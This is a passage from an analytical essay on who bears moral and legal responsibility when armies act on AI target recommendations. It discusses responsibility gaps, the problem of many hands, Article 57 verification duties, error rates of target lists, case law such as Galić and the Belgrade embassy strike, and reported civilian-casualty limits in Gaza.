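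In a later book, Kiener (2025) adds that people might be able to take responsibility at will. This would be a normative power, an ability to change what one owes to others by declaring it, as one does in making a promise. A general could then make himself answerable for his targeting software's errors, and he would owe explanations and perhaps apologies that he did not owe before. He could not make himself guilty in the same way, because the declaration would add nothing to his guilt if he was already at fault, and blaming him would be a pretence if he wasn't.

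The same difficulty affects the "moral gambit" of Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard. *A Moral Bind* (2023) describes their proposal as allowing armies to use an autonomous weapon only if some human accepts responsibility in advance for actions that nobody could have predicted or intended. Taddeo and Blanchard thus accept that otherwise no one would be responsible for such harms. Applied to targeting, the proposal could do some practical good, because the general who approved the threshold should be the one to accept responsibility, not the lieutenant at the screen. But agreeing to be culpable does not make a careful person so, and a lieutenant who accepts responsibility because his superior told him to has not freely agreed to it.

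Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* is the flattest denial that technology creates a responsibility gap. He treats responsibility as a flexible set of practices, which include asking people for their reasons as well as holding them to account. Where one practice does not apply, others may. This counts against Matthias if he means that nobody can be responsible in any sense. It is a weaker objection to the narrower claim that nobody deserves blame, since the flexibility Tigard describes does not by itself identify anyone who does.

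Perhaps that narrower gap does not matter much. *Are we heading towards a post responsibility era* (2022), a post on an Oxford ethics blog, asks whether people should sometimes overcome their desire to blame someone. That may be good advice about lifts, but it is riskier in war. Sparrow points out that prosecuting war crimes makes no sense unless courts can identify who is responsible. Losing the threat of prosecution would probably change how armies fight.

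### A careful officer and a wrong name

Imagine an officer whose targeting software was tested in the same territory by people who did not build it. They found that only two in every hundred people it marked were not fighters. The software marks a man, and she looks for other evidence. A drone watches his house for two days and records him meeting known fighters. An informant who knows nothing of the software also names him. After a lawyer reviews the file, the officer orders the strike for an hour when the man's family is out. He turns out to have been a schoolteacher who was carrying his dead cousin's phone and had met the fighters to settle the cousin's debts.

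It is hard to find anyone here who deserves blame. Nobody would deserve it either if an experienced analyst with an equally good record had replaced the software and drawn the same conclusion from the same phone. Himmelreich defines a responsibility gap as a case in which a machine does something for which no one is responsible, although a human who had done the same thing would have been. The schoolteacher's death does not meet this definition, because it is a blameless accident of a kind that human advice has always produced. Matthias also accepts that such cases occur. When a technician loses a remote-controlled rover in a Martian sandstorm, he says, society blames nobody and shares the cost.

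The software can still make an attack harder to explain afterwards. An inquiry can ask an analyst what she saw in the phone records, but the network may provide only a number. In this case the officer can supply most of the missing explanation, because she has her own reasons from the drone and the informant. If she had relied on the score alone, she would have had no explanation to give the family, and she would not have been careful.

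Software can leave no one to blame for a mistake that would be a human analyst's fault. Suppose the software had marked the teacher because it had learned to treat frequent changes of address as a sign of militancy, in a war that had driven most families from their homes. A human analyst who reasoned like that would be culpably careless. With software, the carelessness would have to belong to the people who trained or tested it, and they may not have been careless if they looked hard for errors of this kind and missed one. That would leave a real gap in responsibility, but only if thorough testing missed the pattern and independent checks happened to agree with the mistake. This is possible, but very different from the hasty approvals that officers described to +972.

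Even if no one were to blame for the first death caused by a machine's error, it would be hard to say the same of later deaths from that error. If a system wrongly marks a man as a target because he uses a dead relative's phone or has moved house often, and he is killed, someone should investigate before a second man dies for the same reason. If nobody does, the people who decided not to investigate are to blame for the second death.

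## The view that responsibility is spread thin or falls on the wrong person

Critics who hold the third main view of machine recommendations think that most mistaken strikes repeat an earlier mistake, and that a dozen people may each have had a chance to stop them. These critics accept that people are responsible and do not dispute lawyers' view that duties cannot pass to software, but they object to the way armies arrange the work. It can leave the approving officer with little to judge, and if something goes wrong she may take the blame for other people's choices.

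### The problem of many hands

Long before armies had this kind of software, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) observed that many officials contribute to a modern state's decisions in many ways, which makes it hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. He called this the problem of many hands. Suppose that six people had a part in the strike on the man with the second-hand phone.

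| Person | Controls | Knows | Probably does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data labeller | Which past cases count as fighters | The labelling rules and the files she received | How the army will use the scores |
| Developer | What data the model uses and how he tests it | Average error rates | Anything about this man |
| Officer who sets the threshold | How many people the system marks | The accuracy check and the demand for targets | Any of the names |
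| Analyst | Whether to look for evidence against the recommendation | The man's score and file | Why the score is high |
| Lawyer | Whether to object | The law and the file | What the analyst left out |
| Approver | Whether the strike happens | A summary and the expected civilian harm | Sometimes, that software proposed the name |

Real armies divide the work differently, and one officer may do several of these jobs, but the knowledge that would expose the mistake is often scattered in this way. The developer knows that the model relies heavily on phone records, and the analyst has the man's number, but the two may never speak.

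Thompson rejected two common solutions, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole, and preferred to test each person separately. His test, restated in *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson 2017), holds someone responsible for an outcome if she helped to cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He also shows that the usual excuses are weak. An approver might say "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", which is probably true in a large headquarters. But her replacement could say the same, as could every officer after that, so nobody would be responsible for the strike even though someone had to approve it.

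Careless ignorance is no excuse either, so the officer who set the threshold cannot defend himself by saying he had never heard of the man with the phone. An officer who says he had no choice usually means that someone else chose his options. Thompson would judge him on the options he really had, such as sending the file back.

Thompson also advises describing the harm precisely. It may be impossible to say who is responsible for civilian deaths in a campaign, but much easier to say who dropped the rule requiring a second source.

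Under these tests, two people who push a car off a cliff together can each be fully to blame. The word "dilution" is misleading because blame is not a fixed quantity that people divide among themselves, and adding a lawyer to the process does not in itself reduce the analyst's blame. A person is less to blame when she knows less or can do less, and the division of labour often has that effect. Thompson admits that even after an inquiry using his method has blamed everyone it can, the harm may be out of all proportion to the faults it has found. For example, a labeller who hurried through a hundred files did something only slightly wrong, but it may have contributed to the death of a family.

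### When approval becomes a formality

Dorsey and Bo warn that software that nominates targets can crowd out human judgment. The warning is worth taking seriously because an officer who picks a target has to find reasons to attack it, whereas one who is given a target only has to notice a reason not to, which is hard if the file contains only reasons to attack.

Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, distrust the word "support" because it implies that the software strengthens the human role. They describe agency as shared between people and machines, and see a risk that in some situations the human will not think critically enough. They say the effect depends on context and that outsiders can rarely establish exactly what a system contributed to a particular strike.

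Woodcock and Dorsey describe a shift from questioning intelligence to approving machine outputs. They defend the delays that targeting staffs dislike, because those delays give people time to check, doubt and weigh the law. An officer who has to telephone a colleague for a second source may learn that someone else now has the target's phone. An integrated screen can remove the call and the chance to learn this. It would take experiments to measure how often people under pressure accept wrong advice.

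The clearest testimony comes from Gaza. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) cites an officer who told +972 that he added nothing beyond a rubber stamp. This does not excuse him, because he knew he was not judging the targets and approved them anyway. His approval also gave everyone who relied on it a false assurance that someone had checked the targets. If the pilot or the senior officer would have acted differently without that assurance, his approval did more harm than no approval would have done.

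According to the officers, however, the approving officer's superiors had stopped requiring anyone to examine the underlying intelligence. An officer who insisted on examining it would have done more than his orders required and fallen behind. He is still to blame for what he signed, but less than the people who made it normal to approve targets without examining the intelligence.

In her doctoral thesis *Techno-legal tinkering in war*, which draws on interviews with American and Dutch practitioners, Klonowska (2026) argues that decision support can constrain deliberation because nobody can contest and verify every output. She does not conclude that this excuses commanders. In her view, they must ask whether relying on the system is reasonable in the particular situation, and managing its uncertainties is now part of their job. That demands a lot of a commander who may not know which results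 came from software.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the nearest human in a highly automated system can protect the technology, much as the front of a car protects the driver by crumpling in a crash. The operator takes the blame for a failure she had limited control over, and the system keeps its reputation.

One of her cases is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Early on 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the plant's cooling system. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and water drained away from the core. The backup pipes could not replace it because someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this. The operators had no direct reading of the water level,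 so they inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they decided there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission criticised the plant's whole approach to safety, but also wrote that the equipment was good enough to keep the accident minor if people had not failed. Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse. She adds that their instruments misled them, that managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running, and that workers had instructions to test valves and document the tests in a way that saved time and money.

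An officer who sees a building marked as military on a screen is in much the same position as a reactor operator reading the wrong tank. But the reactor operators had to act at once, and they were trying to prevent harm. An officer who doubts a target can usually leave it alone. If she attacks because of a bad display, she deserves more of the blame than they did.

Elish thinks some automated systems do not produce a crumple zone. In the mid-1980s, a software fault caused a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 to give patients massive overdoses, while the technician's display indicated that no dose had been delivered. The press blamed the computer, and the lawsuits were against the manufacturer. The publicity came nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had found the cause. Elish expects blame to fall on operators mainly in the first days after a highly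 publicised accident. By that reasoning, an officer who approved an attack on a school is far more likely to become a scapegoat than one who approved an attack on a single house, which may never attract an inquiry.

She writes about public blame, particularly in the United States, rather than legal liability, but she points out that formal rules can have the same effect. US aviation law makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, even though the autopilot flies for most of the trip. The view that responsibility stays with the commander has the same structure. The advantage of such a rule is that someone must always answer for what happens, but the rule becomes unfair when the inquiry stops with that person.

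### Who sets the threshold and the pace

If the approver often has little control, more control lies with the people who decided how she would work. This suggests that responsibility moves up the hierarchy instead of disappearing.

The threshold is the clearest example. Suppose that lowering it adds 2,000 names to a list, and that 500 of them belong to civilians. The officer who lowers it exposes 500 civilians to attack in one decision, while an analyst who approves one of those names without checking it exposes one. The officer can better judge the overall risk because he can ask for a new accuracy check at the lower setting, but he doesn't review the individual people on the list.

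Klonowska's interviews add a reason to look at whoever sets the confidence thresholds. Many systems attach a confidence score to each result, and she reports that users often find the scores frustrating. Armies have experimented with setting thresholds in advance so that users will be less likely to reject the system. If the software then shows only the results above the threshold, the user sees a list with no sign of doubt, and someone else has decided how much doubt is acceptable. Klonowska warns that a confidence score does not measure doubt in the legal sense, so the person who set the threshold may have made a legal judgment while appearing only to adjust a setting.

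Senior officers also decide how long each target is checked, often without saying so. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026) quotes a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day. At five hours of checking per target, the longest time The Washington Post reported for the Israeli systems, this would take 1,875 people working eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds each, it would take just over two. A general who sets that daily goal and assigns 50 people to it has ruled out careful checking, whatever his written directives require.

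Some time pressure comes from the enemy. A rocket crew may drive away in three minutes, and an officer who waits may lose soldiers or civilians on his own side. But an officer can usually wait a day and check again on a man who sleeps at home every night. Human Rights Watch argues that a force cannot excuse skipping precautions by pointing to time pressure that its own choice of method created. This seems right as a moral claim too, though a commander could reply that a slower campaign gives the enemy time to recover and may lead to more deaths in total. He would need evidence, because a commander who simply wanted more targets would say the same.

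Leaving old data in place is a third choice made far from the strike. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reporting that American analysts knew the target database was out of date on Minab, where US forces bombed a school. A former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst said in a documentary that staff routinely warned their superiors about records that had gone years without review, although the rules required one every three to five years. He said the leadership considered this level of maintenance acceptable. This is one person's account, and the Pentagon had made no official statement on the strike by mid-July. If he is right, the most important mistake came long before anyone opened the file, and the people who made it had been warned.

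Thompson says officials have "design responsibility" when they know that a structure is faulty and have the power to change it, but leave it alone. Because the structure is often the work of many people, some of whom have left, he recommends appointing specific overseers in advance, with enough independence and knowledge to do the job. An army could name one officer to answer for the threshold and another to answer for the age of the data. This would be better than asking a general to accept blame for whatever the software does, since each officer would control what she answers for. But people with enough inside knowledge tend to depend on the insiders they oversee, as Thompson concedes, and secrecy would make this worse.

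### What software adds to an old bureaucracy

Defenders of current practice can object that none of this is new. Thompson's 1980 account of many hands was about ordinary government, the targeting manual already provided for committees and lawyers, and air defence crews were receiving advice from SAGE in the late 1950s. If many hands did not ruin responsibility before, they can argue, better software should not do so now.

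The objection is right about the structure, but software changes how it works. Older systems mostly followed fixed rules, so the same input always gave the same output. Nadibaidze and colleagues give the example of calculating an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. An officer who doubted the result could redo that calculation by hand, but she cannot redo the work of a model that learned from millions of records.

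The model may also change. Klonowska calls the constant retraining and adjustment "tinkering" and reports that software engineers already do it near the front. She told the University of Amsterdam (2026) that armies usually cannot test the updated systems adequately and that a small change in the code can have large consequences. An analyst who learned last month when to distrust the scores may misjudge them this month. The engineer is a seventh person involved, and may work for a private supplier, whose liability is a separate matter.

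Machine recommendations also let commanders approve more mistakes, because the number of targets analysts could find used to limit the number of errors, even when staff were careless with each file. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that US forces struck about 5,000 targets in Iran in 96 hours, or about 52 an hour, and that 2,000 of those targets came from Grok, a language model built by xAI. The Pentagon reportedly hopes to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour.

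Opacity in these systems is only partly new. Human Rights Watch describes several kinds, including models whose reasoning nobody can read and interactions between linked components that nobody fully understands. But it also lists classified information, trade secrets, missing documents and lack of training. Armies had most of those problems before, and people can fix them. If an officer cannot question a recommendation because nobody trained her to, that is the result of someone's decision about training.

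The effect of a system's apparent objectivity is harder to assess. Anna Rosalie Greipl argues in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) that developers' assumptions enter a system at every stage, starting with the choice of what to build. She imagines software that identifies threats by how people walk. It could flag a civilian who uses a walking aid or moves in a way that the training data did not include. An officer who already found the civilian suspicious would take the result as confirmation. A human scout's report could mislead the officer in the same way, but the officer would know that the scout's opinions might have shaped it.

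Klonowska's account of frustrated users is some evidence that soldiers don't simply defer to the scores, since many evidently distrust them. But an army that responds by hiding low scores, instead of finding out why its soldiers object, removes one of the few checks they still provide.

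## What must be checked before acting on a recommendation

An officer who distrusts a score still has to decide how thoroughly she must check the person it describes before attacking. The main rule for attackers is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. States argue little about its text, but they have never agreed how much checking is enough. The amount required largely determines whether an officer who relied on software was careful or careless.

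### What Article 57 requires

The humanitarian law institute in Sanremo (IIHL, 2021) divides the article into seven duties. The widest is to take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. People who plan or decide on an attack must also do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. They must choose weapons and tactics that limit harm to civilians, and refrain from the attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive. The remaining duties are to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful, to warn civilians where circumstances permit, and, when several targets offer a similar advantage, to choose the one whose attack endangers civilians least.

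The duty to verify covers the officer who approves a name. It probably also covers the officer who sets the threshold, because he decides in bulk whom the force will consider attacking. A contractor who labelled training data a year earlier is hard to describe as planning an attack, though a lawyer could argue that the duty of constant care obliges the army to supervise her work.

Lawyers usually define a feasible precaution as one that is practicable in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account, so doing everything feasible does not mean doing everything possible. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, interprets this as weighing the civilians a precaution would save against its military disadvantages, such as slower operations, extra staff or fighters who escape. On his reading, a state may skip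 a precaution if those disadvantages are too great, but it may never use them to justify deliberately attacking civilians. The attack must also still satisfy the rules on distinction and proportionality without the precaution.

This fits the usual definition, but it leaves the army to estimate both sides of the comparison. One way to test those estimates is to look at the army's past practice. For example, the Israeli army's reported prewar rule on second sources suggests that getting a second source was once feasible, though war leaves less time for every check.

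A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) called the duty to verify targets "high but not absolute". In its view, a commander must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence, and must direct his forces to use the available technical means to identify targets. The second requirement can be a reason to use software. If a force has a tool that would reveal a clinic inside a suspected arms store, an officer who does not use it may be in breach. The committee also thought that a few failures do not prove precautions inadequate if the precautions have worked in a very high percentage of cases. A commander could cite this view to defend a targeting system, but he would first have to count the system's failures.

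The duty to cancel an attack matters more when software keeps scoring people after an officer has approved a strike. If a man's score drops sharply at noon and the aircraft leaves at two, the force needs a way to get the new score to someone who can stop the strike. Britain declared when it ratified the Protocol in 1998 that this duty binds only people with the authority and the practical possibility to cancel. An army could exploit that reading by not sending new scores to anyone with that authority. The officers who designed the process that way would have failed in their own duty to do everything feasible to verify the target.

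### How much doubt protects a person

Article 50 of the Protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if they are in doubt about his status. Article 52 contains a similar presumption for houses, schools and other objects that normally serve civilian purposes. Some doubt nearly always remains in war, so armies have had to decide how much doubt triggers these presumptions.

Under Britain's *Manual of the Law of Armed Conflict* (2004), a person is given the benefit of the doubt and treated as a civilian only if "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the information from all available sources. The manual adds that this rule does not override the commander's duty to protect his troops or preserve the military situation.

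The Pentagon's earlier law of war manual held that "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects", according to Defence Connect's *Presumed civilian status added to US Law of War*. Its drafters feared that a presumption would encourage fighters to hide among civilians, according to Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*. In July 2023 the Pentagon reversed its position. Commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The Pentagon also added a section on verifying targets, with examples of common precautions.

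A military lawyer complained in Articles of War that the new text does not specify what degree of certainty overcomes the presumption, so a legal adviser cannot tell a commander when he is certain enough. Every practitioner the lawyer had consulted disliked the change. A companion post disputes a claim that the presumption already reflected American practice, because the doctrine cited did not require a presumption.

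The American wording looks more protective because it presumes that a person is a civilian, but "indicates" sets a low bar for overcoming that presumption. If a flag from the software counts as information indicating that a man is a fighter, the presumption no longer protects the people the software flags, who need it most. It is more sensible to read the information available as including the system's record of mistakes. The British wording makes it easier to take that record into account, because a known error rate is a reason for doubt that a commander must assess.

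Neither manual gives a percentage, and the complaint about missing standards would apply equally to human informants. Software makes the problem harder to ignore because it attaches a number to each person. But a score of 83 is an 83 per cent probability only if testing has shown that about 83 in every 100 people with that score are fighters.

### Where a check can catch a mistake

Wolf divides the use of a targeting system into stages and looks for a precaution at each, whereas most discussion of precautions concerns the officer at the screen. He illustrates the stages with +972's description of Lavender, without vouching for its accuracy. He argues that the duty to verify must cover every stage, because care at one stage can be wasted at the next. For example, staff might establish beyond question that a factory makes munitions, then order pilots to bomb from too high to tell it from similar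 civilian factories.

The first step is legal qualification, in which people decide whom or what the force may lawfully attack. They may qualify one individual or a whole class, such as the active members of an armed group. Wolf finds no sign that Lavender or similar systems make this decision, so the usual precautions apply, namely legal advice and accurate intelligence about the group. If the class is too broad, good software won't correct the error. For example, if the lawyers meant fighters but the order covers all members of Hamas, the system may correctly identify clerks as members and recommend them as targets.

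The force then chooses how to sort people into that class. Soldiers can do it face to face, analysts can do it from files, or software can propose names for analysts to approve. The precaution is to compare the methods' false positive rates before choosing. Wolf sees no inherent reason for software to do worse. If it does, the force has to justify the additional civilian deaths by the gain in speed. The duty to verify is a reason to use software when it has a lower false positive rate and its burdens are acceptable.

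Wolf writes most about the features a method uses to recognise a target. Some features are the legal reason for the attack. For example, if a man is a lawful target because he is carrying ammunition to an armed group, a camera might detect him doing so. Other features are proxies, which only tend to accompany the legal reason. In a war between regular armies, a uniform is an excellent proxy. Where fighters wear no uniform, software can combine many weak proxies. Lavender's proxies reportedly included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

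In Wolf's illustration, 90 per cent of people who show all ten of a system's weak proxies are fighters. Among people who show only nine, the share of fighters might be 80 or 75 per cent, depending on which proxy is missing, and among those who show eight it might be 70. A feature that points the other way, such as being a woman, might reduce it to 0.1 per cent. The first precaution is therefore to measure what share of the people picked out by a given combination are civilians, because otherwise nobody can tell what further precautions would achieve. If 20 per cent are civilians, a force has a strong reason to pay for a better combination that would halve that rate. At 1 per cent, halving it would save far fewer people, and cost may decide the matter. If the rate is extremely high and no human corrects it, the attacks may be indiscriminate, and then no saving in cost can justify them.

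The checks at this stage also cover the threshold for a match. In Wolf's example, people who fully match a pattern are fighters 99 per cent of the time, but only half of all fighters fully match it. Accepting people who match 90 per cent of the pattern would include more fighters but also more civilians. Wolf thinks the commander should estimate both increases before deciding whether a stricter threshold is feasible.

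Once the system is running, faulty software or hardware can flag people who do not fit the pattern at all. Testing and repair guard against this. An analyst then confirms or rejects each name. She can look at some of the same data and judge whether the result seems right, which Wolf calls a human plausibility test. The value of this test depends on her time, training and working hours, and on how well she can understand the system. She can also check the person against a feature that the software did not use. This second check is usually more useful, because phone records that caused the software's mistake may well mislead her too.

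Wolf adds that an analyst should know about biases the software can learn from its training data. If most fighters in the data belong to one ethnic group and most civilians to another, the software may treat ethnicity as a sign of being a fighter. If it were later used in a region where the civilians belong to the first group, it would flag those civilians too often. Somebody has to notice the change of region, and the analyst can do so only if she knows where the data came from.

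Finally, the force has to identify and locate the man it has put on the list. A soldier who recognises an enemy uniform classifies and locates the person wearing it in one glance, so existing targeting procedures do not separate the two steps. Software that picks names out of records does separate them, which adds a second way to kill the wrong person. Wolf asks how often "Where's Daddy?", a program that reportedly alerted officers when a listed man reached his home, would send an alert when he had not. A phone may not be with its owner, since relatives borrow phones. If 93 per cent of the names on a list are right and the tracker finds the right man 95 per cent of the time, about 88 per cent of strikes will hit the intended fighter, assuming that the two kinds of error are unrelated.

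### What a check does to the list

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the quality of the check. Suppose software screens 1,000,000 people, of whom 30,000 are fighters, and flags 90 per cent of the fighters and 1 per cent of the civilians. The supplier could truthfully advertise that it classifies 98.7 per cent of people correctly. But the software flags 9,700 of the 970,000 civilians along with 27,000 fighters, so about 26 per cent of the people on its list are civilians.

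| Check on the 36,700 names | Fighters left | Civilians left | Share of list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27,000 | 9,700 | 26% |
| Removes 10% of the civilians and no fighters | 27,000 | 8,730 | 24% |
| Removes 80% of the civilians and 5% of the fighters | 25,650 | 1,940 | 7% |

Confirming that each person is male, as some Israeli officers reportedly did, could easily be the weaker check. If one in ten of the civilians on the list was a woman, it would remove only the women and leave 8,730 civilian men. The stronger check would probably need evidence that the software had not used, such as a drone's observations or an independent informant. It would remove 7,760 civilians from the list, along with 1,350 fighters.

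It would also take 100 analysts 23 eight-hour working days, at half an hour a name. The stronger check leaves 1,940 civilians on the list, and there is no rule on whether an error rate of 7 per cent is acceptable. But the check does give the approving officer a much better starting point for looking for evidence about the particular man.

The threshold also needs its own check. Suppose, in the same example, that a lower setting flags 95 per cent of the fighters and 3 per cent of the civilians. This adds 1,500 fighters and 19,400 civilians to the list. An officer who counted only the fighters found would record an improvement, even though just over half of the people on the list would now be civilians.

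The share of fighters in the population has an equally large effect on the reliability of each flag. If the army moves the same software to a region where only 3,000 people in a million are fighters, and it flags fighters and civilians at the same rates as before, 79 per cent of the names will be wrong. An officer who learned to trust the software in one region would make a serious mistake by trusting it equally in one with far fewer fighters.

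### When it is reasonable to rely on someone else

No one on a targeting staff can check everything personally, so the legal question is when it is reasonable to rely on others. Courts had begun to answer that question before software produced target lists.

The best-known test comes from the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), the trial of a general whose troops sniped at and shelled civilians in besieged Sarajevo. The judges held that nobody may attack a person when it is not reasonable to believe, in the attacker's circumstances and with the information available to him, that the person is a combatant. Clothing, activity, age and sex may help to show a person's status. For proportionality, the judges asked what civilian harm a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected. That standard suits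 identity just as well, because a belief is hardly reasonable if the attacker ignored evidence he had.

Under this test, an officer who knows that a quarter of a list is wrong cannot rely on a flag alone. She would also have difficulty defending herself if she could easily have checked the error rate or the man's file and did not. But if her superiors told her that the list was 99 per cent accurate, her belief might be reasonable even though the figure was false.

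The Galić judges also had in mind evidence that a soldier can see. A sniper can see that a woman is carrying water, but an analyst with a man's score may see nothing that bears on what he does. The test still works, but the analyst has to seek out the kind of evidence the sniper gets by looking. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must show that no reasonable person could have believed the victim was a combatant. An officer could therefore fail in the duty to verify without coming close to a conviction.

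NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999 is the closest precedent for acting on another agency's mistaken identification. It killed three people and injured about 15. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav agency that procured arms. An American intelligence officer had its street address and three maps, none of which marked the headquarters or showed where the embassy now stood. The officer worked out the position with a land navigation technique that gives only an approximate location. According to the ICTY committee's report, reviewers then validated the coordinates against databases that had the embassy in the wrong place, a process the report called circular. Late in the process, another intelligence officer suspected that it was the wrong building, but the warning never reached the senior managers who might have stopped the strike.

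The committee concluded that the aircrew bore no responsibility. It also thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because officials of another agency had given them wrong information. The CIA dismissed one intelligence officer and reprimanded six senior managers, and the United States agreed to pay $28 million to China and $4.5 million to the families of the dead and the injured. The ICTY's *Prosecutor's Report on the Nato Bombing Campaign* (2000) records that the prosecutor, Carla Del Ponte, opened no criminal investigation into any part of the air campaign.

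A commander whose software named the wrong man could argue that he is in the same position as those leaders. The argument has some force for a pilot, or for a general who approves a summary and has good reason to think his staff checked the file. It is much weaker for an officer who knows that the system regularly errs. The leaders in 1999 had no warning about this building, but someone using the imaginary list above would know that about one name in four was wrong. The committee was also advising a prosecutor about criminal guilt, not issuing a judgment, and it did not decide whether the United States had done everything feasible to verify the target. A state can breach that duty without anyone being guilty of a crime, as an arbitral commission found when it held Eritrea liable for bombing Mekele, Ethiopia, in 1998.

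In the embassy case, several reviewers looked at the target, but their databases shared the same gap, so their agreement added almost nothing. The same can happen if an analyst confirms a machine recommendation using a database that supplied the software's data, or one that already lists the person because the software flagged him. Before counting a second source, the analyst needs to know where its information came from. A force also has to give junior officers who have doubts a quick way to reach someone with the power to cancel the attack.

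The Supreme Court of Israel set a stricter standard in *Public Committee Against Torture v. Government*, its 2006 judgment on the army's policy of killing suspected militants. The court refused to declare such killings always lawful or always unlawful. It treated members of the armed groups as civilians who lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. Before attacking such a person, the army needs properly verified information about his identity and activity, and it bears a heavy burden of proof. According to the court's official summary, the information must be "well based, strong and convincing". If doubt remains, the army must examine the case carefully before it attacks, and it should arrest the person instead where that is possible without too great a risk to soldiers.

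The requirement to verify activity is the hardest for a system like Lavender to meet. The court held that a civilian takes a direct part in hostilities if he gathers intelligence on the army, drives ammunition to where fighters will use it, or sends others to attack. Selling fighters food or medicine, giving money and spreading propaganda do not count as direct participation. A grocer who supplies a militant group may phone the same people as its fighters, and software that scores resemblance to known militants may be unable to tell him apart from them, so someone has to find out what he does.

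The army could object that the court was considering planned killings of individuals, and that its conditions are unworkable in a full-scale war with thousands of targets. That may be true of the preference for arrest, but it is less convincing for the information required, because Article 57 also requires attackers to verify who their targets are, however many there are. The judgment also allows the army to attack a man between operations if he has joined a group and repeatedly takes part in its attacks. The army can therefore rely partly on membership, but it must still show what part the man plays.

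The court also required a thorough and independent investigation after each such attack, to establish whether the army had identified the right person. If investigators identified the dead in a random sample of strikes recommended by software, the army would have a measured rate of false positives under wartime conditions. This would be much better evidence than a rate based on a sample that staff check against the army's own files, and approving officers could use it to decide how much more evidence they need before the next strike.

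## Judging proportionality with machine estimates

An officer who has carefully confirmed that a man is a fighter must still satisfy the proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I before bombing the man's house, because other people may be inside. The rule counts injuries and damage to civilian property as well as deaths. According to the ICRC, such harm can be lawful only if the attacker has also taken all feasible precautions to avoid or reduce it. An officer who could easily have waited until children in the house left for school therefore breaks the law even if the harm was not excessive.

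The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, sets a stricter test for conviction. The prosecutor must show that the accused launched the attack knowing the civilian harm would be "clearly excessive" in relation to the overall military advantage. "Clearly" excludes borderline cases, and "overall" lets the accused point to gains beyond the single strike.

Both texts concern what the attacker expected beforehand, and neither gives a formula. There is no common unit for civilian deaths and destroyed rocket launchers. At a 2007 course for American military lawyers, one of them asked a panel of an Israeli legal planner, a Red Cross adviser and an American scholar whether there was any consensus on what "excessive" meant. Their answers ranged from harm that would "shock the conscience" to harm that was simply unreasonable. The Galić test of a reasonably well-informed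 person does not settle the matter, because two such people may disagree.

### From blast radius to approval level

Military staffs call civilian harm from an attack collateral damage, and they estimate it in steps. They plot the target, choose a weapon and work out the area its blast and fragments would reach. They then identify the civilian buildings in that area and estimate how many people will be inside at the time of the attack, often from a table of population densities.

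Suppose a large bomb would affect 1,000 square metres of housing, and the table gives four people per 100 square metres at night and one at midday. The bomb would put 40 people at risk at night and 10 at midday. A smaller bomb that affects 300 square metres would put 12 at risk at night and three at midday.

The staff compares the estimate with a limit that senior officers set in advance, which the American military called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) explains that a strike may go ahead without higher approval if the estimate is below the limit. Geoffrey Corn, a law professor cited in Dorsey's later article *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* (2026), says the Americans designed the limit to send difficult decisions up the chain of command, not to define how much harm the law allows. The limit was sometimes zero, so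 any expected civilian death required a senior officer's approval. The Pentagon had dropped the limit from its doctrine by 2018.

With a limit of 20, a mid-ranking officer could approve every option in the example except the large bomb at night. If he approves the small bomb at night, with 12 people at risk, he has obeyed the limit but may still have broken the law. Waiting until noon would reduce the number to three, if the target is at home then. The officer also has to consider what the target's death would achieve. The limit is the same for every target in this example, but 12 deaths may be excessive if the target guards a warehouse, while a higher number may not be if he is about to order the shelling of a town.

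### The limits reported for Gaza

Two of +972's sources, whose account the AI Incident Database reproduces, said the army tied limits on civilian deaths to a target's rank. They said it decided early in the war that it could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for every junior Hamas operative whom Lavender marked, whereas it had previously authorised no civilian deaths in assassinations of low-ranking militants. For some battalion and brigade commanders, they said, it authorised more than 100 civilian deaths.

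The New York Times reported similar figures in December 2024. It had interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and reviewed dozens of military records, according to The Jerusalem Post. A Reuters summary in Dawn said that immediately after 7 October 2023, mid-ranking officers received authority to strike a wide range of targets where up to 20 civilians risked being killed. Nukta reported that this meant the military could attack rank-and-file militants at home among relatives and neighbours. A few times, commanders approved strikes on Hamas leaders that put about 100 civilians at risk.

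The records make the newspaper's account stronger than one based on anonymous interviews alone. But a limit of 20 does not mean that 20 people died in each strike, or that officers approved every strike below it.

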